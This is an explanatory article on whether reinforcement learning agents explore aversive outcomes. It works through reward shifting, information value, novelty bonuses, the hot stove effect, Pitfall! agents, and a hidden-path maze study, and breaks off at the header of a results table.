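# Can reinforcement learning agents explore aversive outcomes, and how can novelty be valued?

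## Reward, punishment and exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent receives a number after each action, and training pushes it towards behaviour that maximises their total. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and control systems, and psychologists and neuroscientists use its mathematics to model how animals and people learn.

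People sometimes watch horror films, look at pictures of injuries and, in some laboratory experiments, press buttons that give them electric shocks. An agent that maximises total reward seems unlikely to do anything similar, because it should avoid whatever lowers the total. Whether it could, and whether novelty could be the cause, depends on what "reward", "punishment" and "novelty" mean in reinforcement learning, where the everyday senses of all three words are a little misleading.

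### How an agent values its actions

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the reward as a number. In their example, a robot that collects empty cans gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

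A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less because the agent multiplies each one by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, γ is 0.99 and the task ends with a reward of 1. That reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favors reaching it sooner.

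An exercise that Sutton and Barto set their readers shows how punishment enters the sum. The rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the task ends, and γ is 0.5. It is easiest to work backwards:

- the last reward is worth 2;
- one step earlier the total is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4;
- before that, 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8;
- before that, 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6;
- at the start, −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.

If the only alternative is to stand still and collect nothing, the agent accepts the −1 reward. It needs no curiosity to do this, because it knows every reward in advance. With γ at 0.2, the same sequence is worth about −0.33, so the agent stands still. A reward maximiser therefore routinely accepts an unpleasant step when something good follows soon enough. The harder cases are those where the agent does not know what follows, or where nothing good follows.

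### A negative reward is only a lower number

A reinforcement learning agent treats reward and punishment as numbers on the same scale, with no difference in kind like that between pleasure and pain. Sutton and Barto describe a never-ending task on a grid of cells, in which the agent gets +10 for leaving one special cell, +5 for leaving another, −1 for bumping into the edge, and 0 otherwise. If 1 is added to every reward, bumping into the edge brings 0, an ordinary move brings 1, and the task has no negative rewards.

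The agent's best policy is the same as before. Whatever it does, it collects the extra 1 at every step, and the discounted sum of that endless bonus is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). For any constant c, the value of every state rises by c/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and c at 1, the rise is 10. Under a policy of moving at random, the centre cell goes from 0.7 to 10.7 and a bad corner from −1.9 to 8.1. The gap between them stays at 2.6, and only gaps affect choice. (The result concerns which policy is best. How fast an agent finds that policy is another matter, and standard learning methods can do much worse after a shift of this kind.)

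Adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behaviour when the task can end early. Suppose a maze's exit is three steps away, each step has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight out has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and wandering for ever has a value of −10, so the agent leaves. If 2 is added to each reward, every step brings +1, so walking out is worth 2.71 and wandering is worth 10. The agent now stays in the maze, because it receives the added reward at every step for ever if it wanders, but only three times if it leaves.

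The reversal comes from the convention for how a task ends. Sutton and Barto treat the end as a final state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step. The designer added 2 to the other rewards but left this one at 0. If the designer had also added 2 to it, leaving would have been worth 17.29 and wandering 10, so the agent would have left, as it did before the change.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and proved that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids an action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has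 a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. Moving the reward range to between −1 and 0 is enough to make the first agent behave like the second. These idealised agents cannot run on any computer, and Martin and colleagues caution that practical ones may behave differently, but the same reversal occurs in the maze without an idealised agent.

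To correct for this, *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends that designers tune the value of the final state, lowering it when rewards are positive so that the agent avoids that state.

An outcome is aversive, in the sense that matters here, when it is worse than an available alternative. A negative reward can therefore be a good outcome for an agent, as −1 is when every other option brings −5.

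### Three ways into a bad state

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) sorts exploration methods by the information they use. These categories give three quite different reasons why an agent would enter a state worse than the alternative.

An agent can reach aversive outcomes by chance. Many agents take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action the rest of the time. If an agent acts at random on 10% of its steps and one of its four actions is harmful, it will take the harmful action on about 2.5% of steps, even if it already knows the action is harmful. Amin and colleagues note that this creates a safety problem in robotics, because an agent that explores at random can repeat an unsafe action many times.

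An agent may also explore by calculation, holding beliefs about several ways the world could work and planning for how those beliefs will change as it learns. Amin and colleagues call this deliberate exploration, and Bayes-adaptive models are its main example. Such an agent will enter a state that is probably bad if finding out would improve enough of its later choices. There is an exact break-even point, where the expected gain from those choices equals the expected loss from entering the state.

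The remaining reason is intrinsic value, where the agent generates its own reward for meeting something new. Some designs add this reward to the one set by the task (the extrinsic reward), and others drop the task's reward while the agent explores. Either way, the learning procedure treats the intrinsic reward like any other reward. Sutton and Barto place the computation of all reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same body or machine, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

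An observer who sees an agent enter a bad state once cannot tell these reasons apart, but changing the conditions can separate them. Suppose an agent reaches a door that leads to a small penalty, and it has only one step left. An agent that calculates whether exploring will improve its later choices will leave the door shut, because it has no later choices. An agent with a reward for novelty may still open it. After a thousand passes through the door, the novelty reward will have faded to almost nothing, while an agent that acts at random will keep opening the door at the same rate as at the start.

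The method Amin and colleagues call probability matching combines chance with reasoned belief. The agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as though that world were the real one. It can enter a bad state because that state is good in the world it drew.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

Researchers often use "novelty" and "surprise" as if they were interchangeable. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) argues that this has caused confusion in both engineering and neuroscience. It defines something as novel when nothing in memory matches it closely enough, and as surprising when it differs from what the observer predicted. A driver who finds her car locked after pressing the unlock button is surprised, even though the situation is familiar. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the reverse case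 of a kitchen that looks novel without its fridge but doesn't surprise anyone who knew the fridge was going away for repair.

Information gain, by contrast, measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs about how the world works. Barto and colleagues discuss it under the name "Bayesian surprise", which makes it easy to confuse with ordinary surprise.

An example with a pack of cards can show how all three differ. Surprise is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to an event, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Information gain is the distance between the observer's beliefs before and after the event, in the same unit. The player in this example has drawn cards from ordinary packs thousands of times.

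| What the player draws | Novelty | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven of clubs, from a well-shuffled ordinary pack | Low | 5.7 bits | 0 |
| The seven of clubs, from a pack that is equally likely to be ordinary or to hold nothing but sevens of clubs | Low | 0.97 bits | 0.86 bits |
| A card of a design the player has never seen, after the dealer has reliably described it and said it is next | High | About 0 | About 0 |

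In the top row the card had a probability of 1 in 52, but the player learned nothing about the pack from drawing it. In the middle row the same card was much less surprising and far more informative, because it raised the probability of a trick pack from 50% to 98%. An agent rewarded for surprise would prefer the ordinary pack and keep drawing from it forever. An agent rewarded for information gain would prefer the doubtful pack, and would have no reason to keep drawing once it knew which pack it had.

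*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) treats novelty and surprise as two points on a continuous scale, set by a single parameter in a family of information measures. That may be right mathematically, but the difference still matters in practice because agents tuned to different points will seek out different things.

Some evidence suggests that novelty works as a reward in people. Xu and colleagues had 12 participants search for a goal image by clicking through a network of ten other images, with four possible clicks at each and no feedback until they reached the goal. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions on average, but the participants took 118. The researchers fitted a model that keeps separate values for expected future reward and expected future novelty, so a click to a familiar image can be worth making if it leads towards rarely seen ones.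 Seeking novelty explained the participants' exploration better than seeking surprise or reducing uncertainty did. However, the sample was small, and nothing in the network was unpleasant, so the experiment doesn't show how much discomfort novelty could outweigh.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) simulates agents in a dangerous grid, with patches of ice, where the agent slips unpredictably, and lava, which ends the episode. Each agent ran five times for 10,000 steps, with only intrinsic reward. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions of where it would slide, and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for control over what happens next stayed where it started and never died.

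The agent went to the ice because of an intrinsic reward and into the lava by accident. Those deaths carried no penalty beyond losing any reward it might have earned in the rest of the episode, so the agent was not overriding a punishment to gain knowledge.

### Why choice alone cannot show aversion

Suppose a volunteer presses a button that shocks her when she could have pressed a harmless one. One common way to describe a person as a reward maximiser is to find reward values that make her choices optimal. This method would give the shock a higher value than the harmless outcome, and would do the same for any outcome anyone chose. It would then be true by definition that nobody chooses an aversive outcome, and no experiment could show otherwise.

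A related problem arises in machine learning, where developers often train agents on a function inferred from preferences instead of a reward written by hand. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to one such function does not change how well it fits the preferences. When developers then use the function as a reward, however, the constant can determine whether the agent should end its task early. Preferences of this kind rank the options without showing where zero lies, or whether the preferred option was pleasant or merely less unpleasant than the other.

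A test therefore needs a measure of aversion that is separate from the choice being explained. Researchers can ask people to rate an outcome, record how hard an animal works to escape it, or find out how much someone would pay to avoid it. None of these is perfect. A person who has just chosen to look at a gruesome picture may rate it more mildly to justify her choice, so it is better to collect ratings beforehand or from other people. Paying is itself a choice, but it can still measure aversion if people have nothing left to find out when they make it. If someone would pay a dollar to avoid a shock she has already felt, and later presses an unmarked button that might deliver the same shock, this is evidence that she dislikes the shock and that something else outweighed the dislike.

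The problem looks smaller for an artificial agent because the designer wrote the reward and can read it directly, but that reward may combine a task reward with a novelty bonus. If a state carries a task (extrinsic) reward of −1 and a novelty reward of +3, an agent that prefers it to a state worth 0 has chosen the larger total. Judged by the total, the agent never knowingly picks the worse option except at random, so the answer to whether it can seek out bad outcomes is trivially no, as it was for the volunteer. For artificial agents, the separate measure is the extrinsic reward, before adding any bonus or later benefit.

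## A bad experience that is worth having: the two-option choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two options at every step, forever. The safe option always gives a reward of 0. The unknown option has a 20% chance of being good, giving +1 every time, and an 80% chance of being bad, giving −1 every time. One trial reveals which it is. The expected reward from that trial is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an agent that looks only one step ahead always chooses the safe option.

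### The break-even point

An agent that plans further ahead also counts what it will do after the trial. If the option is bad, the agent returns to the safe one and loses nothing more. If it is good, the agent collects +1 at every later step, and those rewards add up to γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ). There is a 20% chance of this, so trying the unknown option has a value of

−0.6 + 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ).

The trial's value reaches zero at γ = 0.75. With γ at 0.5, the trial is worth −0.4, and the planner declines it. With γ at 0.9, it is worth −0.6 + 1.8 = +1.2, and the planner accepts it even though it will probably be worse off on the next step. The 1.8 is the value of information, the extra reward the agent expects because the trial will improve its later choices.

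The trial can be worthwhile because a bad result lasts only one step, while the agent can repeat a good result forever. With γ still at 0.9, the planner would accept a penalty of up to 2.5 instead of 1. If the penalty stayed at 1, it would accept any chance of success above one in eleven. Without discounting, the trial is worthwhile only if the agent has more than four steps left, counting the trial itself. The calculation also assumes that the agent survives a bad result and can go back. Researchers have used the same kind of planning to model mice that approach an unfamiliar object.

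The safe option's reward need not be 0. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins described in 1979, is the sure reward per step that would leave an agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the unknown option first. In this case, it is the expected discounted reward from trying the option and keeping it only if it is good, divided by the expected discounted time spent on it. With γ at 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 1.2. The agent spends one step on the trial and has a 20% chance of spending all the later steps on the option, which count for 9 after discounting, so the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The index is 1.2/2.8, or about 0.43. The agent should therefore give up a sure 0.4 per step, but not a sure 0.5, to try an option that loses 0.6 on average at first.

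The index falls to 0 at γ = 0.75, the break-even point from before, and to −0.6 at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts. The index is most useful when there are many unknown options. Gittins proved that always picking the option with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward if the options are independent and only the picked option can change.

A planner of this kind can still miss the best option. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a guaranteed reward of 21. Crawling to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If γ is high enough, the ideal caterpillar checks the bush and returns to the weed for good if the bush is empty. If γ is low, it stays on the weed, even when the bush has better food.

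### A loss with nothing to learn

Now suppose the unfamiliar option is certain to give a reward of −1. The agent has never tried this option, but its designer has given it an accurate model of the rewards. Trying the option would lose 1 unit of reward and teach the agent nothing, so the planner never does it, whatever the value of γ.

A novelty bonus can make the agent try the bad option. If the agent gets 1.5 for its first visit to an option, and has already used up the bonus on the safe one, the bad option brings −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. This is more than the 0 it would get from the safe option, so it tries the bad one once. Any first-visit bonus above 1 has this effect. A bonus that shrinks gradually can make the agent choose the bad option repeatedly. If the bonus is 3/√n on the nth visit, the agent takes the penalty eight times before the bonus falls to 1, which lowers its total task reward by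 8.

When the option had a 20% chance of being good, both the planner and the novelty seeker could have tried it. Only the case where the option is certain to bring a loss distinguishes an agent that values information from one that values novelty.

### The hot stove effect

Most learning agents do not plan for how their beliefs will change. Lidayan and colleagues model many common methods as "certainty-equivalent", meaning that at each step the agent follows the policy that looks best under its current beliefs, as if it would never learn anything more. In the original two-option choice, such an agent does not choose the option whose average reward is −0.6. Such agents can also give up too soon on an option they have already tried.

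Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They offered it as another explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change. Denrell later explained in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect arises because a learner that avoids whatever it rates badly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

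We can calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose one option gives a reward of +2 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, and the alternative gives 0. The learner doesn't know this. It keeps choosing the first option as long as that option's average reward so far is at least 0, and switches permanently to the alternative if the average falls below 0.

The learner starts with a total of 0 and gives up when the total reaches −1. Let r be the chance that it eventually gives up.

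- Half the time the first payoff is −1, and it gives up at once.
- Otherwise its total is 2, and it must fall by three points, one at a time, to reach −1. The chance of ever falling by one point is r, so the chance of falling by three is r³.

This gives r = ½ + ½r³. The relevant solution is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, so the learner abandons a good option about 62% of the time, usually after a single bad payoff.

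If the payoffs are +1 and −2 instead, the option is worth −0.5 on average. A learner who is lucky at first will overrate it, but will keep sampling it and eventually give it up. A learner who underrates a good option stops sampling it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Denrell extends the argument to learners who sample an apparently inferior option less often rather than dropping it entirely.

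### People caught in learning traps

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) looked for this asymmetry in people. They had 88 students play a computer game about surviving on a planet of beans, which differed in shape and number of speckles. Players started with 100 units of energy and earned 5 cents for each unit they had at the end. Eating a good bean added 10 units, eating a bad one took away 10, and every turn used up 1. The game showed each of 36 beans three times, and players who didn't eat a bean learned nothing about it.

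Afterwards, the players sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They were right about 77% of the bad beans they had seen in the game but only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50% for both. Players who mistook a bad bean for a good one would discover the mistake by eating it, but if they mistook a good bean for a bad one, they would avoid it and not find out.

The players also seem to have explored too little. If good and bad beans are equally likely, tasting a new one costs nothing on average, and a good one can be eaten twice more, so it pays to eat every bean the first time. The players ate a little over 60% of the beans in the first round. (Their energy couldn't go above 100, however, which made good beans less valuable early on.)

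A second experiment, with 208 students who now played for points, tested whether greater attention to bad outcomes could explain the asymmetry. Students who learned a bean's value only if they accepted it showed the same asymmetry. Those who also saw the values of the beans they rejected learned good and bad beans equally well. Greater attention to losses should have affected both groups, so the missing feedback is the better explanation.

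Players also explored more when mistakes lost them fewer points. In another experiment, with 137 students, Fazio and colleagues made good beans worth +10 and bad ones −2 for some players, and good beans worth +2 and bad ones −10 for the rest. The players with small losses accepted 73% of the beans, compared with 63% for the others, and their learning asymmetry was smaller. A planner would also accept more beans under the first set of payoffs.

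Missing feedback explains only part of the players' caution. Even the group that had seen the value of every earlier bean judged more new beans bad than good. Losing points in a game is a mild punishment, so the results may not carry over to pain or disgust.

A person can also fall into a trap by learning too simple a rule. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a false belief that remains stable despite long experience. In their task, participants chose whether to approach cartoon bees. They lost points for approaching bees with two legs and single wings, and earned points for approaching any others. When participants saw the outcome only if they approached, fewer than 25% learned the rule. Most of the others settled on a rule about one feature, such as avoiding every bee with two legs. Most participants who saw every outcome learned the correct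 rule.

The simple rule is stable because participants who follow it approach only good bees and therefore never see that it is wrong. If all four combinations are equally common and each outcome is worth one point, the simple rule earns 0.5 points per bee and the correct rule earns 0.75, so these participants give up a third of the available points. Rich and Gureckis tried several interventions that should have made people less likely to settle on the simple rule, but people still did. *The role of attentional processes* reports two experiments, with 324 participants and eye tracking, in which many people again used a single feature and missed rewards.

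Children may be less prone to these traps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its true structure better. Exploring more can also lead to more losses, because it means approaching more of the things that cause them.

### Starting with estimates that are too high

One remedy for the hot stove effect is to make the learner optimistic. Suppose the learner with payoffs of +2 and −1 begins as though it had already received one payoff of +2. Its total must now fall by three points before it gives up, so the chance of abandoning the option drops from r, or 62%, to r³, or 24%. With two imaginary payoffs of +2, the chance drops to r⁵, or 9%.

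Optimism can also arise by accident. An agent that learns values from experience needs starting estimates, which designers often set at or near 0. Suppose the estimates start at 0, three actions give rewards of −1, −5 and −2, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Once it tries an action, that action's estimate soon falls below 0, so the agent switches to an untried one. It ends up trying all three, including the one that gives −5. If 6 is added to each reward, making them 5, 1 and 4, the agent may try the action that gives 1 first and never try the others, because their estimates are still 0.

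The optimistic agent gets no reward for novelty and doesn't calculate what it might learn. It takes the −5 option because its estimate for that option is too high. If it had begun with accurate estimates, it would have chosen the −1 option first.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a method for agents that estimate values with a neural network. Adding a constant b to every reward shifts the true values by b/(1 − γ), as in the grid task, but the network's initial estimates stay near 0. Learning from the changed rewards is therefore equivalent to learning from the original ones with initial estimates of −b/(1 − γ). If b is −0.5 and γ is 0.99, the agent starts as though every action were worth 50.

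In a maze with a single reward of +1 at the far corner, subtracting a constant from every reward helped the agent learn much faster and worked better than a bonus based on visit counts. Sun and colleagues also tested five harder tasks: Mountain Car (in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley) and four grid mazes, with ten runs for each method. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration in DQN, a standard agent that learns action values with a neural network.

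DQN performed worse with a positive novelty bonus than with no bonus. The bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where one network still predicts another network's output badly. The agent can receive the bonus for a state only after visiting it, so the states it has visited look better than unvisited ones, whose value estimates are still near 0. Subtracting a constant to make the bonus always negative made it helpful, and subtracting a larger constant helped more.

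The novelty seeker that took a certain loss of 1 has the same problem, because it would do so only if it could anticipate its bonus. An agent that learns only from the rewards it has received would need something else to prompt the first visit, such as chance or an optimistic estimate.

Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant in reward shifting. In tasks that can end early, a shift can also change the best policy, as it did in the maze with an exit.

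### Intrinsic reward as a correction

If ordinary agents undervalue information, a bonus can correct for this. Lidayan and colleagues analyse intrinsic rewards using a Bayes-adaptive model, in which each state includes the agent's situation and everything it has observed. They split a state's value into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the situation would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The value of information is how much more an optimal agent would expect to earn from there because of what it has observed. For example, searching an empty part of a maze can be valuable because it leaves less of the maze to search.

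In the original two-option choice, with γ at 0.9, a certainty-equivalent agent values a single trial at −0.6, but the true value is +1.2. A bonus of 1.8 would correct this error exactly, but the right bonus depends on the odds. If the same agent gets the same bonus for trying the option that always gives a reward of −1, it will choose that option and take the loss.

Lidayan and colleagues attribute the failures of intrinsic rewards to mismatches of this kind. For example, a bonus for varied actions can encourage an agent to discover useful ones, but it could also lead a robot to overextend its joints if the bonus is larger than the penalty for damage.

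Potential-based shaping is a form of bonus that avoids permanent distortion. The designer gives every state a number φ, its potential, and the agent receives a bonus of γφ(new state) − φ(old state) at each step. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, so the bonus can reward learning as well as progress.

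Suppose an option always gives a reward of −1, and the potential is 0 before the agent has tried it and 10 afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the first trial brings a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Every later step then brings a penalty of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, whatever the agent does. The discounted sum of these penalties is −9, which cancels the bonus. A planner that counts all the penalties is left with the original loss of 1 and still rejects the option. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead counts the bonus but few of the penalties, so it may try the option.

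Lidayan and colleagues proved two results about when such corrections are safe. The first applies to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. A bonus is guaranteed never to change which algorithm is best if and only if it is potential-based in this way. The second applies to an ordinary agent that learns a policy over many episodes. For this agent, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall during training. It can therefore rise by a sizeable amount only a limited number of times, and after the last such rise the bonus can no longer make a much worse policy look best.

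They tested this on an agent with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. When it instead got a bonus that was not potential-based, for varying its last ten pulls, it kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

A similar contrast appeared in Mountain Car, where the agent gets −1 at each step until it reaches the goal. When the agent received a bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley, it avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far helped it learn to reach the goal sooner.

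These guarantees cover the agent's final policy but don't limit the harm it does itself while learning. In the lever test, when the agent pulled a wrong lever, it only missed a reward. If each of the 99 wrong levers had carried a small penalty, the same bonus could have led the agent to pull many of them before it settled on the right one.

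## Agents that stand still to avoid penalties: Pitfall! and a hidden-path maze

In the 1982 Atari game Pitfall!, the player runs through a jungle looking for treasure. Each treasure is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, but the player loses points by falling down a hole or touching a rolling log. Researchers later used Pitfall! and several dozen other Atari games as a standard test for reinforcement learning agents, which receive each change in the score as a reward.

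Most of these agents did badly at Pitfall! because they ran into the logs and holes long before they reached any treasure. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, observed that random play in the game is more likely to lose points than gain them, and that many simple agents learn to stay put.

Two agents played the game for 200 million frames. Sarsa(λ), which estimated values from hand-designed features of the screen, averaged −0.3 points per game after 10 million frames. After 100 million, all 24 of its runs averaged 0.0, and its average was still 0.0 at the end. DQN finished with an average of about −21 over five runs, which was worse than an agent that never moved.

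### How a learner settles on zero

Suppose an agent can either stand or run, and the nearest treasure is 20 running steps away. Touching a log gives a reward of −1. The agent's value estimates for standing and running both start at 0, and each result moves the estimate for the action taken a tenth of the way towards that result.

1. The agent begins by acting at random. It runs into a log, and its estimate for running falls from 0 to −0.1.
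2. Standing brings 0, so the estimate for standing stays at 0 and is now the higher of the two. From here on the agent stands still, except when it takes a random action.
3. Some of its random running steps are harmless. They move the estimate for running back towards 0, first to −0.09, but can't lift it above 0, because the best the agent expects after a harmless step is to stand still and get nothing.
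4. Only a treasure could lift the estimate above 0. If the agent acts at random on 1% of its steps, as both of Machado and colleagues' agents eventually did, the chance of 20 random steps in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁰. In 200 million frames their agents made only 40 million choices.

This resembles the hot stove effect, but it doesn't depend on bad luck. In Pitfall!, an agent that moves at random loses points on average, so its low estimate of the value of moving is correct for the way it moves. It never learns how many points a more skilful player could score.

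DQN had a further handicap because it replaces every reward with its sign, to handle the large differences in scores between games. A 2,000-point treasure therefore counts as +1 and a log as −1. If the agent touches logs on three separate steps and then finds a treasure, its total reward is −2, even though the game's score has risen by well over a thousand points.

### Bonuses for rarely seen states

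One way to get such an agent moving is to add a novelty bonus to its reward. The classic bonus for visiting a state is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited that state and β is a constant that scales the bonus. The square root is there because the uncertainty of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable.

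Counting works in a small grid but not in a video game, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Nearly every count would be 0 or 1, so every screen would look equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count derived from a model that estimates the probability of each screen given the screens seen so far.

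Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same screen just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n, where n is the total number of screens seen, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting of a screen raises its probability from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is 0.01 × 0.989/0.001, or about 9.9. If the probability rises from 1% to 5%, the pseudo-count is only about 0.24. A screen that changes the model a lot counts as new, even if most of its pixels match familiar screens.

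Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in line with the true number of visits but stayed well below it. A bonus based on the pseudo-count therefore fades more slowly than one based on real visits. They also proved that, for a suitable model, the information gained from a screen is never more than 1/N̂. A bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ should therefore make an agent explore at least as much as an information-gain bonus would.

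*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) kept the formula but used a neural network as the model. Random network distillation (RND) uses no probability model. Its bonus is one network's error in predicting a second network's output. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gave the second network fixed random weights, and *HAC Explore* (2021) describes that network's outputs as random codes for states. The first network trains on the states the agent visits, so it learns to predict the codes of familiar states and makes large errors on unfamiliar ones.

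Because the code for a given screen is always the same, RND is less exposed than some methods to the noisy-TV problem, in which random events hold an agent's attention. But its bonus doesn't exactly match the number of visits, since the error also depends on how similar the state is to others and how the training has gone. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the second network's output from a normal distribution, which also makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks.

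### When a bonus outweighs a penalty

Suppose a state carries a penalty of size p and the alternative pays nothing. With a count bonus, the agent comes out ahead by entering the state as long as β/√N is greater than p, which is the same as

N < (β/p)².

Here N includes the current visit. Bellemare and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If the penalty is 1/128, as in the maze described below, β/p is 6.4 and its square is 40.96, so the bonus exceeds the penalty for the first 40 visits. Over those visits, the agent loses 40/128, or about 0.31, in task reward.

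The square makes the condition sensitive to the size of the penalty. If the penalty doubles to 1/64, the bonus outweighs it for only 10 visits. If β doubles instead, the bonus outweighs the original penalty for 163 visits.

Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), adding the 0.01 to keep the bonus finite for a completely new screen. The bonus is therefore at most 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. In Pitfall!, an agent that treats each loss of points as −1 would be worse off for touching a log, even the first time.

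Comparing one bonus with one penalty leaves out some of the agent's rewards. Standing still also earns a bonus, though a small one once the agent has stood in the same place thousands of times, so the penalty should be compared with the difference between that bonus and the one for exploring. The agent also adds up later rewards, so a log with a penalty of 1 may be worth touching if it stands in front of several new screens with bonuses of 0.5 each. But the agent learns this only if it gets past the log and collects those bonuses, which it rarely does once it has settled on standing still.

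Novelty bonuses worked much better on Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used pseudo-counts, learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues' agent later beat the average human score and occasionally finished the level. The score in Montezuma's Revenge never goes down, so an agent that has found no points loses nothing by collecting bonuses. In Pitfall!, an agent can lose points while exploring, and those losses count against the bonuses.

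According to Machado and colleagues, by 2017 neither count-based methods nor optimistic starting estimates had meaningfully improved an agent's play in Pitfall!. The only successes had come from agents that learned from demonstrations. Some of the strongest agents of the time could sometimes overcome the early losses, but they still did not play the game well. RND did not score above zero either. Go-Explore and Agent57, which later scored well at Pitfall!, do more than add a novelty bonus to the reward.

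Pitfall! is a poor test of how penalties affect exploration, because long distances, clipped rewards and difficult images also affect the results. A controlled test would change only the penalty.

### The hidden path

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They used Mystery Path, one of the memory tests in *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023). The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same. The agent can therefore find the way by trial and error if it remembers which steps were safe.

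The grid version has 7 × 7 cells and four possible moves. *AGaLiTe* (2023) describes a red cross that appears when the agent falls. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps. The agent can see its own position and the goal throughout.

In the basic version, the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. In the penalty version, it also gets −1/128 each time it falls off the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent can avoid every fall. This is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent that still has to find the path will fall a few times, and the penalty might change which cell it should try next. But ten falls subtract only about 0.08 from the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so an agent with a usable memory should still look for the path.

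They compared six neural networks:

- GRU and LSTM, two long-established designs that carry a running summary of what they have seen;
- RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, newer designs related to the attention mechanism in language models;
- Mamba-2, which belongs to a family known as state-space models;
- a network with no memory, as a control.

Each one learned for 20 million steps under each combination of reward and bonus, in ten runs from different random starting points. The score was the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training.

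| Network | No penalty, no bonus | No penalty, E3B | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
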